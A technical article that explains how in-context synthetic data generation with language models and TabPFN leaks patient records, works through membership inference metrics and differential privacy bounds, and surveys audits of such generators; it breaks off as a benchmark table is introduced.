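# Does Generating Synthetic Data Without Training on the Records Protect Privacy? In-Context Generation Compared with Differential Privacy

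## In-context generation and how privacy loss is measured

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate a real dataset closely enough to stand in for it. Organisations make them when they want to share, test or train on data about people but cannot hand over the data itself. One recent method needs no training on the data. For example, a clinic with 32 patients who share a rare disease might paste their rows into a prompt for a large language model (a system that continues text one small piece, or token, at a time) and ask for 1,000 similar rows. The clinic then sends the resulting table to a research partner instead of the real rows.

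This is in-context generation, which produces synthetic records by showing a model real ones in its prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. The clinic's 32 rows are the source records, and a source record in the prompt is an exemplar. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on the source records and so changes its weights. Whether the clinic's choice protects its patients depends on both what the model retains and what the table reveals, which people often confuse.

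### From 32 rows to 1,000

*Risk In Context* (Byun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares generators on 35 public tables, using 32, 64 or 128 real rows at a time, and includes the prompt and settings used. The clinic's procedure would be much the same.

In-context generation starts with choosing which rows to put in the prompt. All 32 patients fit in one prompt, but a larger table requires selection because a model can process only so much text at once. Byun and colleagues cut each table into batches of up to 32 rows so that every row appeared in some prompt, but five of the 35 tables still exceeded the limit of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Selection also affects quality. *TabGen-ICL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that randomly chosen exemplars gave poor synthetic tables. Its method picks the real rows that the output so far represents worst, which presumably puts unusual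 patients into the prompt sooner.

Byun and colleagues prompt the model to mirror the structure and distributions of the examples while "maximizing diversity". Their prompt then describes the table by giving the dataset's name, the column names in order and summary statistics for each column. These statistics also come from the source records. If they include a column's maximum, it is one patient's actual value.

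The exemplars follow the description as unaltered, comma-separated text. *SynLLM* (2025) gives a medical example with columns for gender, age, hypertension, heart disease, smoking history, body mass index, two blood-sugar measures and diabetes. One example row describes a woman aged 45.2 who has never smoked and has a body mass index of 28.5. Nine values like these, a few of them given to one decimal place, may well fit only one person in a small town.

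The remaining two settings are batch size, which is the number of rows to request in one call, and temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. At 1.0, the setting in the benchmark, it draws tokens in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. At 32 rows a call, the clinic needs 32 calls to reach 1,000 rows. Each call includes the full records of all 32 patients, so the model could copy any one of those records in any of the 32 calls.

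In the last step, a script parses the output. Byun and colleagues asked for the rows in JSON, a standard machine-readable format, and retried up to five times when the reply was malformed or had the wrong number of rows. The script then joined the valid batches, dropped any surplus rows, and checked types and dimensions. These checks catch errors such as a missing column, but they don't detect a synthetic patient who is identical to a real one.

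### One column at a time

In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe TabPFN, a network built only for tables that, unlike a language model, takes table cells rather than text as input. They trained it once on around 100 million artificial tables, each drawn from a randomly generated causal model, with some values hidden for the network to predict. A user then supplies a real table as context, and the network makes predictions for new rows in a single pass. This step is called "fitting" in the software, but ordinary use doesn't change the network's weights.

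Prediction becomes generation through the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole row into a product:

p(x₁, …, x_d) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

TabPFN generates each row one column at a time, from left to right. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The first column has nothing to condition on, so the model receives random noise and approximates that column's overall distribution. It then samples each later column from its prediction given the values already drawn. At each step, the context contains the source records as examples from which the model infers how the columns relate. The model uses a classifier for categorical columns and a regressor for numerical ones. It also averages its predictions over random orderings of the columns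 it conditions on, three by default.

The averaging does not remove the effect of the order in which the columns are generated. Tugnoli and colleagues showed that when an effect precedes its causes in the table, the synthetic rows acquire correlations that the real data lack. The basic loop has stayed the same through several versions of the software. *From Data to Program* (2026), which uses version 8.1.0, still generates rows by predicting one feature after another.

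### Why people do this, and what they claim for it

The simplest reason is a shortage of records. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) notes that datasets on rare diseases may hold only a few dozen. Generators trained from scratch on such a table reach their advertised quality only with thousands of rows, according to Byun and colleagues, and with fewer than about 500 they tend to overfit and produce near-copies of their training records. Training is therefore inconvenient for a small clinic, and it might also be the worse choice for privacy.

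In-context generation also avoids the computing power and expertise that fine-tuning requires. When new patients arrive, a team that trained a generator on its own table has to retrain it, while a team using prompts only has to update the rows in the prompt. Many strong models are available only through an API, a web interface that accepts and returns text, and users who can only send prompts can't fine-tune them. Chaibub Neto (2026), in *Using maximal information auxiliary variables to improve synthetic data generation*, describes the field of tabular synthesis as shifting toward general-purpose models like these.

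The privacy argument for in-context generation is that it leaves behind no model whose weights depend on the patients' records. Fine-tuning produces such a model. Anyone who later obtains it can query it as often as they like, and nobody can say with confidence what it still contains. In-context generation leaves the weights unchanged, and a partner who receives 1,000 synthetic rows gets no model to query. The argument is stronger for TabPFN because its makers pre-trained it on artificial tables, so its weights have never held a real person's record from any source.

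All of this is true of the model's weights, but it may not be true of the synthetic table. Kaya's TabPFN tutorial, *Generate synthetic data*, extends the claim to the table when it promises rows that keep the real table's patterns "without exposing individual records". Prior Labs' *Data Generation* documentation also lists privacy-preserving analytics among the uses. The tutorial compares the synthetic table with the real one by column distributions, correlations and a two-dimensional projection. All three comparisons test resemblance, and none would show that a synthetic row copies a real one.

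In-context generation does not prevent a model from copying its exemplars. The prompt contains them word for word, and Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* that a model may repeat them in its output. They give patients' clinical reports as an example. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) report runs in *When Tables Leak* in which an attacker with only the synthetic table could pick out every exemplar.

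### Membership inference and its scores

The standard measure of privacy loss is membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was among the source records. Because the clinic's table contains only people with one rare disease, learning that a neighbour's record was in it reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. Membership is also easier to infer than a record is to reconstruct. An attacker who can reconstruct a record from the output can tell that it was in the data, so a release that resists membership inference also resists reconstruction.

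*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A referee flips a coin and draws a record from the source records on heads, or a fresh record from the same population on tails. The attacker sees the record, studies whatever the data holder has released, and guesses how the coin landed. The paper applies the game to trained models, but the game can also be played with a released table. Any result then has to be reported with the attacker's resources. Byun and colleagues, for instance, tested attackers who had the synthetic table and sometimes a reference sample from the same population, but never the generator's code or parameters.

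An attack gives each candidate record a score and calls it a member if the score passes a threshold. A simple score is the record's closeness to the nearest synthetic row, because a real patient whose record closely matches a synthetic row was probably in the prompt. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members.

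Two measures are commonly used to reduce this to one number. The first is AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The second is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack finds when its threshold is set to wrongly label, say, 1% of non-members as members. Guessing would find 1% of members.

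AUC and TPR at 1% FPR can disagree badly because AUC is an average over people. Suppose the clinic's table contains an exact copy of one patient's record and nothing useful about the other 31 patients. An attacker ranks that patient above every non-member and orders the rest at random. The AUC is then 1/32 × 1 + 31/32 × 0.5, or about 0.52, which looks barely better than chance even though one patient's record is fully exposed. The TPR at 1% FPR is about 4%, four times the rate of guessing, which is at least a sign that somebody is exposed.

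Average accuracy can hide a serious privacy risk or exaggerate a small one. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first does real harm. The second problem arose with a simple attack on an image classifier. The attack was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate among the 1% of images it most confidently called members. It was good at recognising non-members but could not reliably identify members. For reasons like these, privacy auditors now prefer to measure the TPR at a low FPR, and *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses it as the primary metric.

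TPR at a low FPR is unreliable in small samples. Ward and colleagues score an attack on all the exemplars plus an equal number of held-out rows. With 32 of each, one false accusation gives an FPR of 3.1%, so "TPR at 1% FPR" means the share of members found with no false accusations, and a single run provides little evidence. Averaging over many tables and random draws gives much steadier results but again hides the worst case.

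An auditor can test for leaks by placing a canary, an artificial record, among the source records and checking whether an attack can detect it. The clinic could add a thirty-third, invented patient to the prompt, generate the table, and test whether the attack distinguishes that patient from similar invented patients who were left out. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a long practical survey, discusses how to design canaries. Strange ones are usually the easiest to detect in a trained model. When the auditor has only the synthetic output, however, a very strange record may be so improbable that the model never writes it, and the audit then passes without showing that the other records are protected. For text, one remedy the survey reports is a canary that begins like ordinary data and ends oddly. The survey also recommends testing some realistic canaries, because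 people outside the field find them more convincing.

### Differential privacy

An attack that fails shows only that this attack failed. Differential privacy (DP) is a limit of another sort, a mathematical bound on how much one person's record can change the probability of any output, whatever the attacker tries. Let M be the random process that turns source records into a release. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

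Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one patient may multiply the probability of any event by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. An example of an event is "the table contains a man of 62 with a glucose reading of 185". Epsilon and delta define the guarantee, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The factor e^ε is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 2,981 at ε = 8.

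Delta is easy to set too high when there are few records. Ponomareva and colleagues give the usual advice to set it below one over the number of records, for example 1/n^1.1. For 32 patients, that formula gives a delta of 2.2%. But a process that publishes one randomly chosen patient's full row satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/32, or 3.1%. A rule of thumb from large datasets would therefore let the clinic use a delta close to that of publishing a patient's full row. A value such as 0.00001 is much safer.

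The strength of a guarantee also depends on what counts as "one record". If a patient with three visits has three rows, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each row gives the patient only about ε = 3. Some papers define the two datasets as differing by the replacement of one record, and others by its addition or removal. Ponomareva and colleagues count a guarantee under replacement as roughly twice as strong at the same epsilon. Two epsilons are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition of a record and the same rule for how the datasets differ.

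Ordinary in-context generation is also random at any temperature above zero, but this randomness gives no useful DP bound. Suppose each row contains a nine-digit insurance number. The model might reproduce a patient's number somewhere in its output half the time when that patient's row is in the prompt, compared with a chance of around one in a billion when it isn't. The ratio is 500 million, which requires an epsilon of about 20 unless delta is large enough to cover the difference. Methods that satisfy DP have to add calibrated noise or randomness to keep such differences within the bound set by epsilon and delta.

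Two properties make DP workable for synthetic data. The first is composition, which means that the ε and δ values of releases from the same records add up. Two tables released at ε = 1 each have a combined guarantee of ε = 2. The total an organisation allows across all releases is its privacy budget. If the releases use separate groups of people, each person's privacy loss comes only from their own group's release, and the overall guarantee is that of the weakest release.

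Simple addition is pessimistic when a process consults the records very many times. Under the advanced composition theorem, k steps at ε each satisfy a total of

√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + k·ε·(e^ε − 1)

at the price of an extra δ′ on top of the k deltas. For 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01, addition gives 10. The theorem gives about 1.6 with δ′ = 0.00001. A long text is the result of thousands of token choices, so the difference decides whether a guarantee is worth having. For a few large steps the theorem is no help: twelve monthly tables at ε = 1 come to 12 by addition and to a worse figure by the formula.

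The other property, post-processing, means that anything computed from a DP output alone keeps the same guarantee. This is because any statement about the processed result is also a statement about the original output, and the definition already covers every such statement. The clinic's partner can therefore analyse a DP table, train models on it and publish the results without using more of the privacy budget. But if the clinic compares the synthetic table with its real patients and deletes rows that look too close, it has used the source records again, and the original guarantee does not cover the result.

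### How much an attacker can learn at a given epsilon

The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Fix one patient. Let D′ be the source records without that patient and D the same records with the patient added, and let S be the set of outputs after which the attacker says "member". The true-positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], and the false-positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Substitute both into the definition:

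TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues state this bound in *That which we call private* (2019) and credit it to earlier work by Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman. It holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power who already knows every other record in the dataset. It also holds for each person separately, whereas AUC is an average that can hide one person's privacy loss.

If the attacker is allowed 1% false positives and δ is negligible, then at ε = 1 the attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of members (2.718 × 1%), compared with 1% by guessing. At ε = 8 the same calculation gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the outputs for which the attacker says "non-member" gives a second bound, TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ)/e^ε, which is 99.97% at ε = 8.

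| Epsilon | Most members an attacker can find at 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The protection falls quickly as ε rises from 2 to 8, yet Ponomareva and colleagues note that published work and real products widely use values between 1 and 10. They call ε ≤ 1 strong and anything up to 10 "reasonable", but elsewhere in the same survey they describe ε = 10 as formally almost vacuous. Both judgements are defensible because the bound describes the worst case. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) similarly argues that the weak limit at ε = 8 is not a result of loose mathematics, but that a process with that ε may still protect people.

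Measured attacks often fall far short of the proven limit. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on shopping records with a proven ε of 10. A standard attack on it found 7.8% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 5% for guessing. The attack was simple and a better one might have found more, so how much reassurance to take from this result is a matter of judgement. At ε = 8 or 10, confidence in privacy comes mostly from the results of such attacks and very little from the proven limit.

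The inequality also gives a lower bound on epsilon from an attack's results. If an attack identifies 20% of members at 1% FPR, the process has an epsilon of at least ln 20, about 3, so if its developers claim ε = 1, their proof or code contains an error. Small tests limit this use as well. If an attack identifies all 32 members and flags none of 32 non-members, the observed false-positive rate is zero and the implied epsilon is infinite. Auditors therefore replace the observed rate with a statistical upper limit, here about 9% at 95% confidence. The lower bound on epsilon is then at most about 2.4, even though the attack identified every patient in the table.

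## What leaving out training removes from the risk, and what it leaves

How much leaving out training protects a patient depends on who might try to learn the patient's record. Four groups might try: the company that runs the language model, people who use the same model later, people who can query an application whose prompt still contains the records, and the partner who receives the synthetic table. Leaving out training prevents later users of the model from learning the record. It does little to stop the other three groups, because the model still computes its output from the patients' records.

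### Who could learn a patient's record

If the clinic uses an API, each of its 32 calls sends all 32 rows word for word to the company that runs it, so the company can read them without any attack. The contract determines what the company may keep and whether it may train on what it keeps. If it does train on customers' prompts, the patients' records can end up in a model's weights, and the clinic's statement that nobody trained on them is false. The clinic can avoid this by running an open model on its own hardware, which needn't be expensive. The *SynLLM* experiments ran open models of up to 34 billion parameters on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

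Leaving out training reduces the risk that later users of the model could extract the records. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System and measured how much of the training text the models reproduced. The models regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information, the US legal category that includes names and other identifiers. A manual review of 200 outputs found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive content outside the standard definition, such as family relationships and treatment details. Later training doesn't reliably erase memorised content, since up to 87% of what models had memorised in an earlier round of medical training survived fine-tuning on new tasks.

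If the clinic uses in-context generation instead of training the model on its records, someone who queries the model later learns nothing from the clinic's project. The model's original training may have included other patients' records, but the clinic didn't cause that and can't undo it.

The size of this advantage depends on what the clinic would otherwise have done with the fine-tuned model. It could fine-tune on its own machine, generate 1,000 rows, delete the model and send only the rows. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that attacks that query a model become impossible once its owner has released only DP synthetic data and deleted the model or blocked access to it. The same is true for synthetic data without DP. The partner then receives only a table whether or not the clinic trained a model, and knowing that the clinic didn't train one isn't enough to tell which table reveals more.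 Avoiding these attacks is therefore a strong reason not to publish a fine-tuned model, but a much weaker reason not to use one privately.

A prompt can also stay in use, for example if the clinic builds a web page that writes synthetic patients on request and keeps the 32 rows in the prompt. Users can then ask as many questions as they like, and can ask it to repeat the examples. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, describe how attackers of a live company system could gradually reconstruct hidden information from answers that each look harmless. A live prompt is open to repeated questioning, like a fine-tuned model that stays online, but it is easier to correct. The clinic can delete a patient's row from the prompt in seconds, whereas deleting it from a training file doesn't change a model already trained on it.

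The partner who receives the finished table can't ask follow-up questions. But the clinic can't recall the table, and anyone who obtains a copy can study it indefinitely. Ponomareva and colleagues put prompting a model with a real text in the same broad class as fine-tuning on real data, and for both they ask whether the synthetic data could reveal private information from the real data.

| Who could learn a record | With fine-tuning | With in-context generation |
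|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the model, if the clinic doesn't run it itself | Receives the records for training | Receives the records with every call |
| Later users of the model | Can extract what the weights retain | Learn nothing new, unless the company trains on prompts |
| Users of an application that stays online | Can query the fine-tuned model | Can query a prompt that contains the records |
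| Recipients of the table | Can attack the table | Can attack the table |

### Drawing the exemplars secretly at random

Plain in-context generation has one provable guarantee if the data holder has many records and shows the model only a few. Suppose a hospital has n = 10,000 records, draws k = 32 of them at random, tells nobody which ones, and generates its table from those 32 alone. Each patient's record has a k/n chance, or 0.32%, of being in the prompt, and if it isn't drawn, it has no effect on the table.

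Take any set S of possible outputs. Let P₀ be the probability of S when the draw misses the patient, and P₁ the probability when the draw includes the patient. Then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = (1 − k/n) · P₀ + (k/n) · P₁

If the hospital had never held this patient's record, the probability would be P₀. Holding the record changes that probability by (k/n)(P₁ − P₀), which can't raise or lower it by more than k/n. The output therefore satisfies (0, k/n)-DP for any model at any temperature. With 32 of 10,000 records, epsilon is 0 and delta is 0.0032.

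This guarantee limits each patient's chance of being drawn but does not protect those who are drawn. The model could copy all 32 exemplars into the table, names included, and the guarantee would still hold. It would also still look excellent by the measures used for membership inference. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker can find at most 1.32% of members, a tighter limit than the 2.7% allowed at ε = 1. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* interprets delta as the maximum probability that a process has infinite privacy loss. Here that means each of 10,000 people faces a 0.32% risk before the draw, and up to 32 of them are fully exposed after it.

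This is why the usual advice is to keep delta far below 1/n, which is 0.0001 for this hospital. The formula 1/n^1.1 gives 0.00004, and the hospital's delta is 80 times that. Collecting more records doesn't solve the problem, because a prompt with any real record in it has k of at least 1, so k/n is never below 1/n.

The argument also has conditions that common practice breaks. The draw has to be random, which rules out methods like TabGen-ICL that choose examples based on the data. It also has to stay secret, because the 0.32% chance of selection offers no protection once an attacker learns that a neighbour was in the prompt. Finally, the output has to depend on the data only through the 32 records. The benchmark prompt by Byun and colleagues adds summary statistics for each column, and if the hospital computed those from all 10,000 records, every patient would influence the table.

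Delta grows when the hospital draws new exemplars for each call. If it reuses the same 32 for all its calls, delta stays at 0.0032, because the whole table depends on one secret draw. If it makes a new draw of 32 records for each of 32 calls, which would give a more varied table, adding the deltas gives about 0.10. The exact chance that a patient enters at least one prompt is 9.7%, so about 970 patients would be in a prompt. After 313 calls, enough for 10,000 synthetic rows, the sum passes 1 and about 63% of the patients have been in a prompt. Splitting the table into batches so that every row is used in a prompt, as Byun and colleagues did, makes delta 1.

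A delta of 1 guarantees no privacy, since every process satisfies it, including one that sends the raw table to the partner. The clinic with 32 patients has a delta of 1 because all of its records go into the prompt. A shortage of records is one of the main reasons to choose in-context generation, so the people most likely to use it often get no privacy protection from random selection.

### Whether random tokens are enough

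The model also picks each token at random, and some papers treat this as protection in itself. At every step the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. At temperature T, it picks token w with probability

p(w) = exp(ℓ_w / T) / Σ_u exp(ℓ_u / T)

where ℓ_w is the logit of w and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This formula is known as the softmax. It has the same form as the exponential mechanism, a standard DP method that picks an option at random and favours the ones with higher scores.

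Yang and Zhu calculate that if adding or removing one record can shift each logit by at most Δ, generating one token satisfies DP with ε = 2Δ/T. The numerator and denominator of a token's probability each change by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). In the worst case, both changes push the probability in the same direction, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T). By composition, generating L tokens satisfies DP with ε = 2ΔL/T.

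With Δ = 5 and T = 1, each token adds 10 to epsilon, so a text of 100 tokens has an epsilon of 1,000. The guarantee is valid but offers almost no protection, since the bound on an attacker is already close to meaningless at ε = 8. At roughly 30 tokens a row, the clinic's 1,000 rows would have an epsilon of 300,000. Advanced composition doesn't give a smaller total when each token adds this much.

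To reach ε = 1 over 100 tokens, the clinic would have to raise the temperature to 1,000, and the model would produce gibberish. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is 20 higher than another's is almost 500 million times as likely to be picked. At 1,000 it is only 2% more likely, so the model would pick tokens almost evenly from its whole vocabulary.

The true epsilon could be far lower than the upper bound of 1,000, although an insurance number that the model copies half the time already implies about 20. Δ = 5 is also not a measured worst case. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) notes that raw logits have no theoretical limit, which makes Δ infinite and leaves no guarantee unless the logits are clipped (forced into a fixed range). Ordinary generation doesn't clip them.

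Clipping the logits alone doesn't give a useful epsilon either. *DP-GTR* (2025), which rewrites prompts to hide private details, recorded the logits of several models on 1,000 examples and used them to set the clipping ranges. At temperature 1, epsilon per token ranged from 19.4 for a Llama model to 176 for GPT-2. For a hundred tokens from the Llama model, epsilon would total 1,940.

Typical shifts are smaller. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) compared a model's logits with and without a clinical note in the prompt, and more than 95% of the logits in the plotted sample moved by no more than about 1. Even if 1 were the maximum, generating 100 tokens would give an epsilon of 200. The maximum shift matters more than the typical one here, because most of the vocabulary has nothing to do with any patient, and the logits that move furthest are likely to be those for the patient's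 own details.

Methods that achieve a useful epsilon reduce each record's influence before the model picks a token. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) clips token scores to a maximum size of 10, averages them over a batch of 250 prompts, and samples at a temperature of 2. This gives an epsilon of 0.04 per token. With a single prompt, the same formula gives 10 per token.

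The idea that sampling is itself private goes back at least to *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022), which applied it to paraphrasing with GPT-2 and acknowledged that the total budget may grow linearly with the length of the text. *PrivacyRestore* (2024) makes the claim more confidently, arguing that sampling-based generation prevents leakage through the output because it follows the exponential mechanism, with a budget of 2Δ/T. The formula is right if Δ is finite, but whether the output is safe depends on the formula's value and the number of tokens, so a reader needs both to judge the claim.

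Higher temperatures seem to reduce leakage in practice. Yang and Zhu gave GPT-2 two versions of a small database of security incidents and asked for the most frequent type of attack. They drew 250 answers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens at temperatures from 0.1 to 2. The two sets of answers generally became harder to tell apart as the temperature rose. This was a small test on an old model, and 250 samples are too few to measure a probability ratio in the thousands. The result therefore supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

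### Settings that leave no finite epsilon

The softmax bound requires every token to have a nonzero probability of being picked, and common settings violate this. At temperature zero, the model always picks the top token (greedy decoding), so the output is not random. If adding one patient's record changes the top token even once, the datasets with and without that record will always produce different tables. An attacker who knows the other records and can run the same model could generate both tables and see which one the clinic released. No finite epsilon covers this case unless delta is 1.

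Truncated sampling causes the same problem in a less obvious way. Top-k sampling picks only from the k tokens with the highest logits, and top-p sampling only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Every other token gets a probability of exactly zero, and one record can move a token across the cut-off.

Suppose the model, when generating a glucose reading, gives the value 291 a probability of 1% if a certain patient is missing from the prompt and 20% if the patient is included. Under plain sampling, that is an epsilon of ln 20, or about 3. Now suppose the clinic uses top-p sampling with p = 0.9, and 291 falls inside the permitted set only when the patient is included. The probability then goes from zero to at least 20%, so the ratio is infinite and only a delta of at least 0.2 would cover it. *SynLLM* used p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7 for its medical tables.

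These settings can make a leak more or less likely. *Surprise Masking* (2026) explains that a temperature below 1 can make a private string more likely if its tokens are already near the top of the ranking, and less likely if they are further down. Top-p sampling can make a string impossible by excluding one of its tokens. Truncation might therefore protect a patient's rare surname but further expose a value that the model was already likely to copy. It also removes the proof of privacy. Developers use truncation because it usually improves the text, so nobody can state an epsilon for the settings that tend to produce the best-looking synthetic data.

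### Designs that rely on the absence of training

Published designs that rely on the no-training argument differ in what they show the model. In the TabPFN tools and the benchmark by Byun and colleagues, the real rows are in the context, so everything above applies. Other designs are described as keeping individual records away from the model, which is a much better argument for privacy where it is true.

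Three of the four prompt templates in *SynLLM* include example records, although the paper says that its prompts contain only aggregate statistics and medical rules, with no data about individuals. The simplest prompt includes up to five rows drawn at random from the real table. The printed templates for the next two, which add column descriptions and then statistics, also contain example records. Only the fourth, which relies on clinical rules, has none.

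The result about secret draws gives a delta of 0.00005 for a single draw of five rows from the diabetes table, which has 100,000 records. That is small but still five times 1/n. The delta for the same draw from the cirrhosis table, which has 418 records, is 0.012.

The fourth prompt is an improvement, because a model can't copy a row from a prompt that doesn't contain it. But it still includes exact statistics from the source records, such as means, standard deviations, ranges and the percentage of patients in each category, and these have no DP guarantee. Suppose the mean age of the clinic's 32 patients is 41.80, and it becomes 42.30 when one more patient joins. Anyone who sees both figures can calculate 33 × 42.30 − 32 × 41.80 and learn that the new patient is 58. Ponomareva and colleagues say that any analysis of sensitive data, including counts and variances, should use DP.

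*SynLLM* sensibly merges rare categories into "Other" before they reach the prompt. The partner also sees only rows generated from the statistics, not the statistics themselves, so the calculation above would be much less precise. The risk is probably far lower than with exemplars, but it has no proven limit. Adding calibrated noise to the statistics first could provide one.

The paper's privacy scores don't isolate leakage from the prompt. They combine the distance between synthetic and real rows with the share of exact duplicates, and higher is better. Removing the real rows from the prompt sometimes raised the score, as expected: Yi 6B, a small open model, went from 0.27 to 0.78 on the diabetes data. But OpenChat 3.5 fell from 0.42 to 0.26 on the cirrhosis data, even though the prompt had no rows to copy. Its output may have been realistic enough to land near real patients, or the model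 may have seen the table in its original training, since the dataset is public. The paper includes no membership inference attacks, and it describes its assessment as an empirical audit, not a formal certification.

In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) worked inside a secure environment to turn real clinical documents into abstract descriptions of structure and writing style, with instructions to leave out patient-specific details. A language model then wrote synthetic notes from these descriptions and a set of diagnosis codes, and the team fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on the results, so the final model never trained on a real note. Each description still comes from a real document, however, and Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they rely mainly on prompt instructions to suppress protected health information. If an identifying detail gets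 into a description despite the instructions, it can pass into a synthetic note and then into the new model's weights. They suggest automated filters as an additional safeguard but report no test of whether any identifying details got through.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Zero*, go furthest by using no real patient records as seeds. Their system starts from a disease, builds a standard outline from medical reference sources, samples attributes such as age and smoking status from population statistics, and has a language model write the symptoms and test results. They produced 60,000 records covering 98 diseases and claim "zero privacy risk".

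The claim is strictly correct for a hospital whose records played no part in any step, because removing a patient changes nothing and epsilon and delta are therefore both 0. It is less certain for everyone else, because the language models that write the records, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, learned from enormous collections of text that may include real case descriptions. The reference sources also need checking, because one of them, a Chinese medical database that the paper abbreviates as CMA, shares its name with a set of real records in the evaluation. Lai and colleagues state that the comparison data never served as seeds, so these may be separate parts of one resource, but the zero values depend on that separation.

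The drawback is that such data contain no information about any particular hospital's patients. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that without real data it may be very hard to produce good synthetic data, or even to judge how good they are. For example, Patient-Zero's main statistical check compared 200 generated patients with population figures from the system's own knowledge base, the same kind of figures that had guided the sampling. Agreement shows that the sampling worked as intended, but not that the patients resemble those of any real clinic. A partner who wants to study the 32 people with the rare disease would learn nothing about them from such data.

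## Testing synthetic tables for leaked records

The clinic can test for some of what its table reveals before sharing it. It knows which patients were in the prompt, so it can run membership inference on the finished table and count how many of them the attack identifies. Researchers have done this for hundreds of tables made by in-context generation. The attacks did only a little better than guessing on most tables, but on some they identified nearly every exemplar.

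### Setting up the test

The test needs real records that the generator was never given. A synthetic row close to a patient in the prompt might be a copy, or it might describe a common kind of patient, and only a comparison with patients outside the prompt can show which. The clinic should pick these held-out patients at random before it generates anything. If they differ from the patients in the prompt in something else, such as year of admission, an attack can score well by detecting that difference rather than copying.

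Holding out records is difficult when there are only 32. If the clinic holds out eight and the attack wrongly identifies one of them as a record in the prompt, the false-positive rate is 12.5%. The clinic could instead split its patients into random halves, generate a table from one half, attack it, and repeat with new splits. There is no model to train, so each repeat needs only a few more calls. However, this tests prompts with 16 patients, which probably leak more than prompts with 32.

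Auditors run several attacks and report the highest score, because each attack tests for one kind of leak. Running many similar attacks adds little. Ward and colleagues tried three attacks that treat a row as a point in space and use the distance to the nearest synthetic row, the number of synthetic rows nearby, or the estimated density of synthetic rows at that point. The three attacks' scores were almost perfectly correlated.

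A score for the whole table can hide the patients most at risk, so the clinic should also score rare rows separately. Byun and colleagues call a category rare if at most 5% of rows share it. For a numeric column, they divide the range into 20 equal intervals and call a value rare if its interval holds at most 5% of rows. When an attack is too slow to run on every record, *ReMIA* (2026) targets the record furthest, on average, from its nearest neighbours, because isolated records tend to be the most vulnerable.

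An attack may find no leaked records because it is weak. *CoRTeC* (2026) checks for this by running its attacks on real training rows in place of synthetic ones, a leak that any useful attack should detect. Only three of its four attacks detected it on both datasets, so a reassuring score from the fourth would have been little evidence of privacy.

Even a good set of attacks can miss leaks it doesn't test for. One common gap is in testing hospital databases, where a patient's details may be spread over linked tables of visits, prescriptions and test results. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, shows that attacks on one table at a time systematically underestimate how exposed such a patient is.

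### A benchmark of 35 tables

The broadest test of in-context generation for tables is the benchmark by Byun and colleagues. They set aside a fifth of each of 35 tables, drew 32, 64 or 128 rows from the rest, and repeated each draw with three random seeds, for 315 combinations of table, sample size and seed. Three generators received the rows as context: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini (a small commercial model from OpenAI) and TabPFN v2. Four baselines used the same rows. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, TVAE compresses rows and learns to rebuild them, and TabDiff learns to turn random noise into rows. SMOTE, which uses no neural network, creates a row halfway between a real row and one of its nearest neighbours.

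They then ran 13 attacks on each synthetic table and kept the best result. The table below gives the averages. Its last column is calculated from the third, as explained further down.

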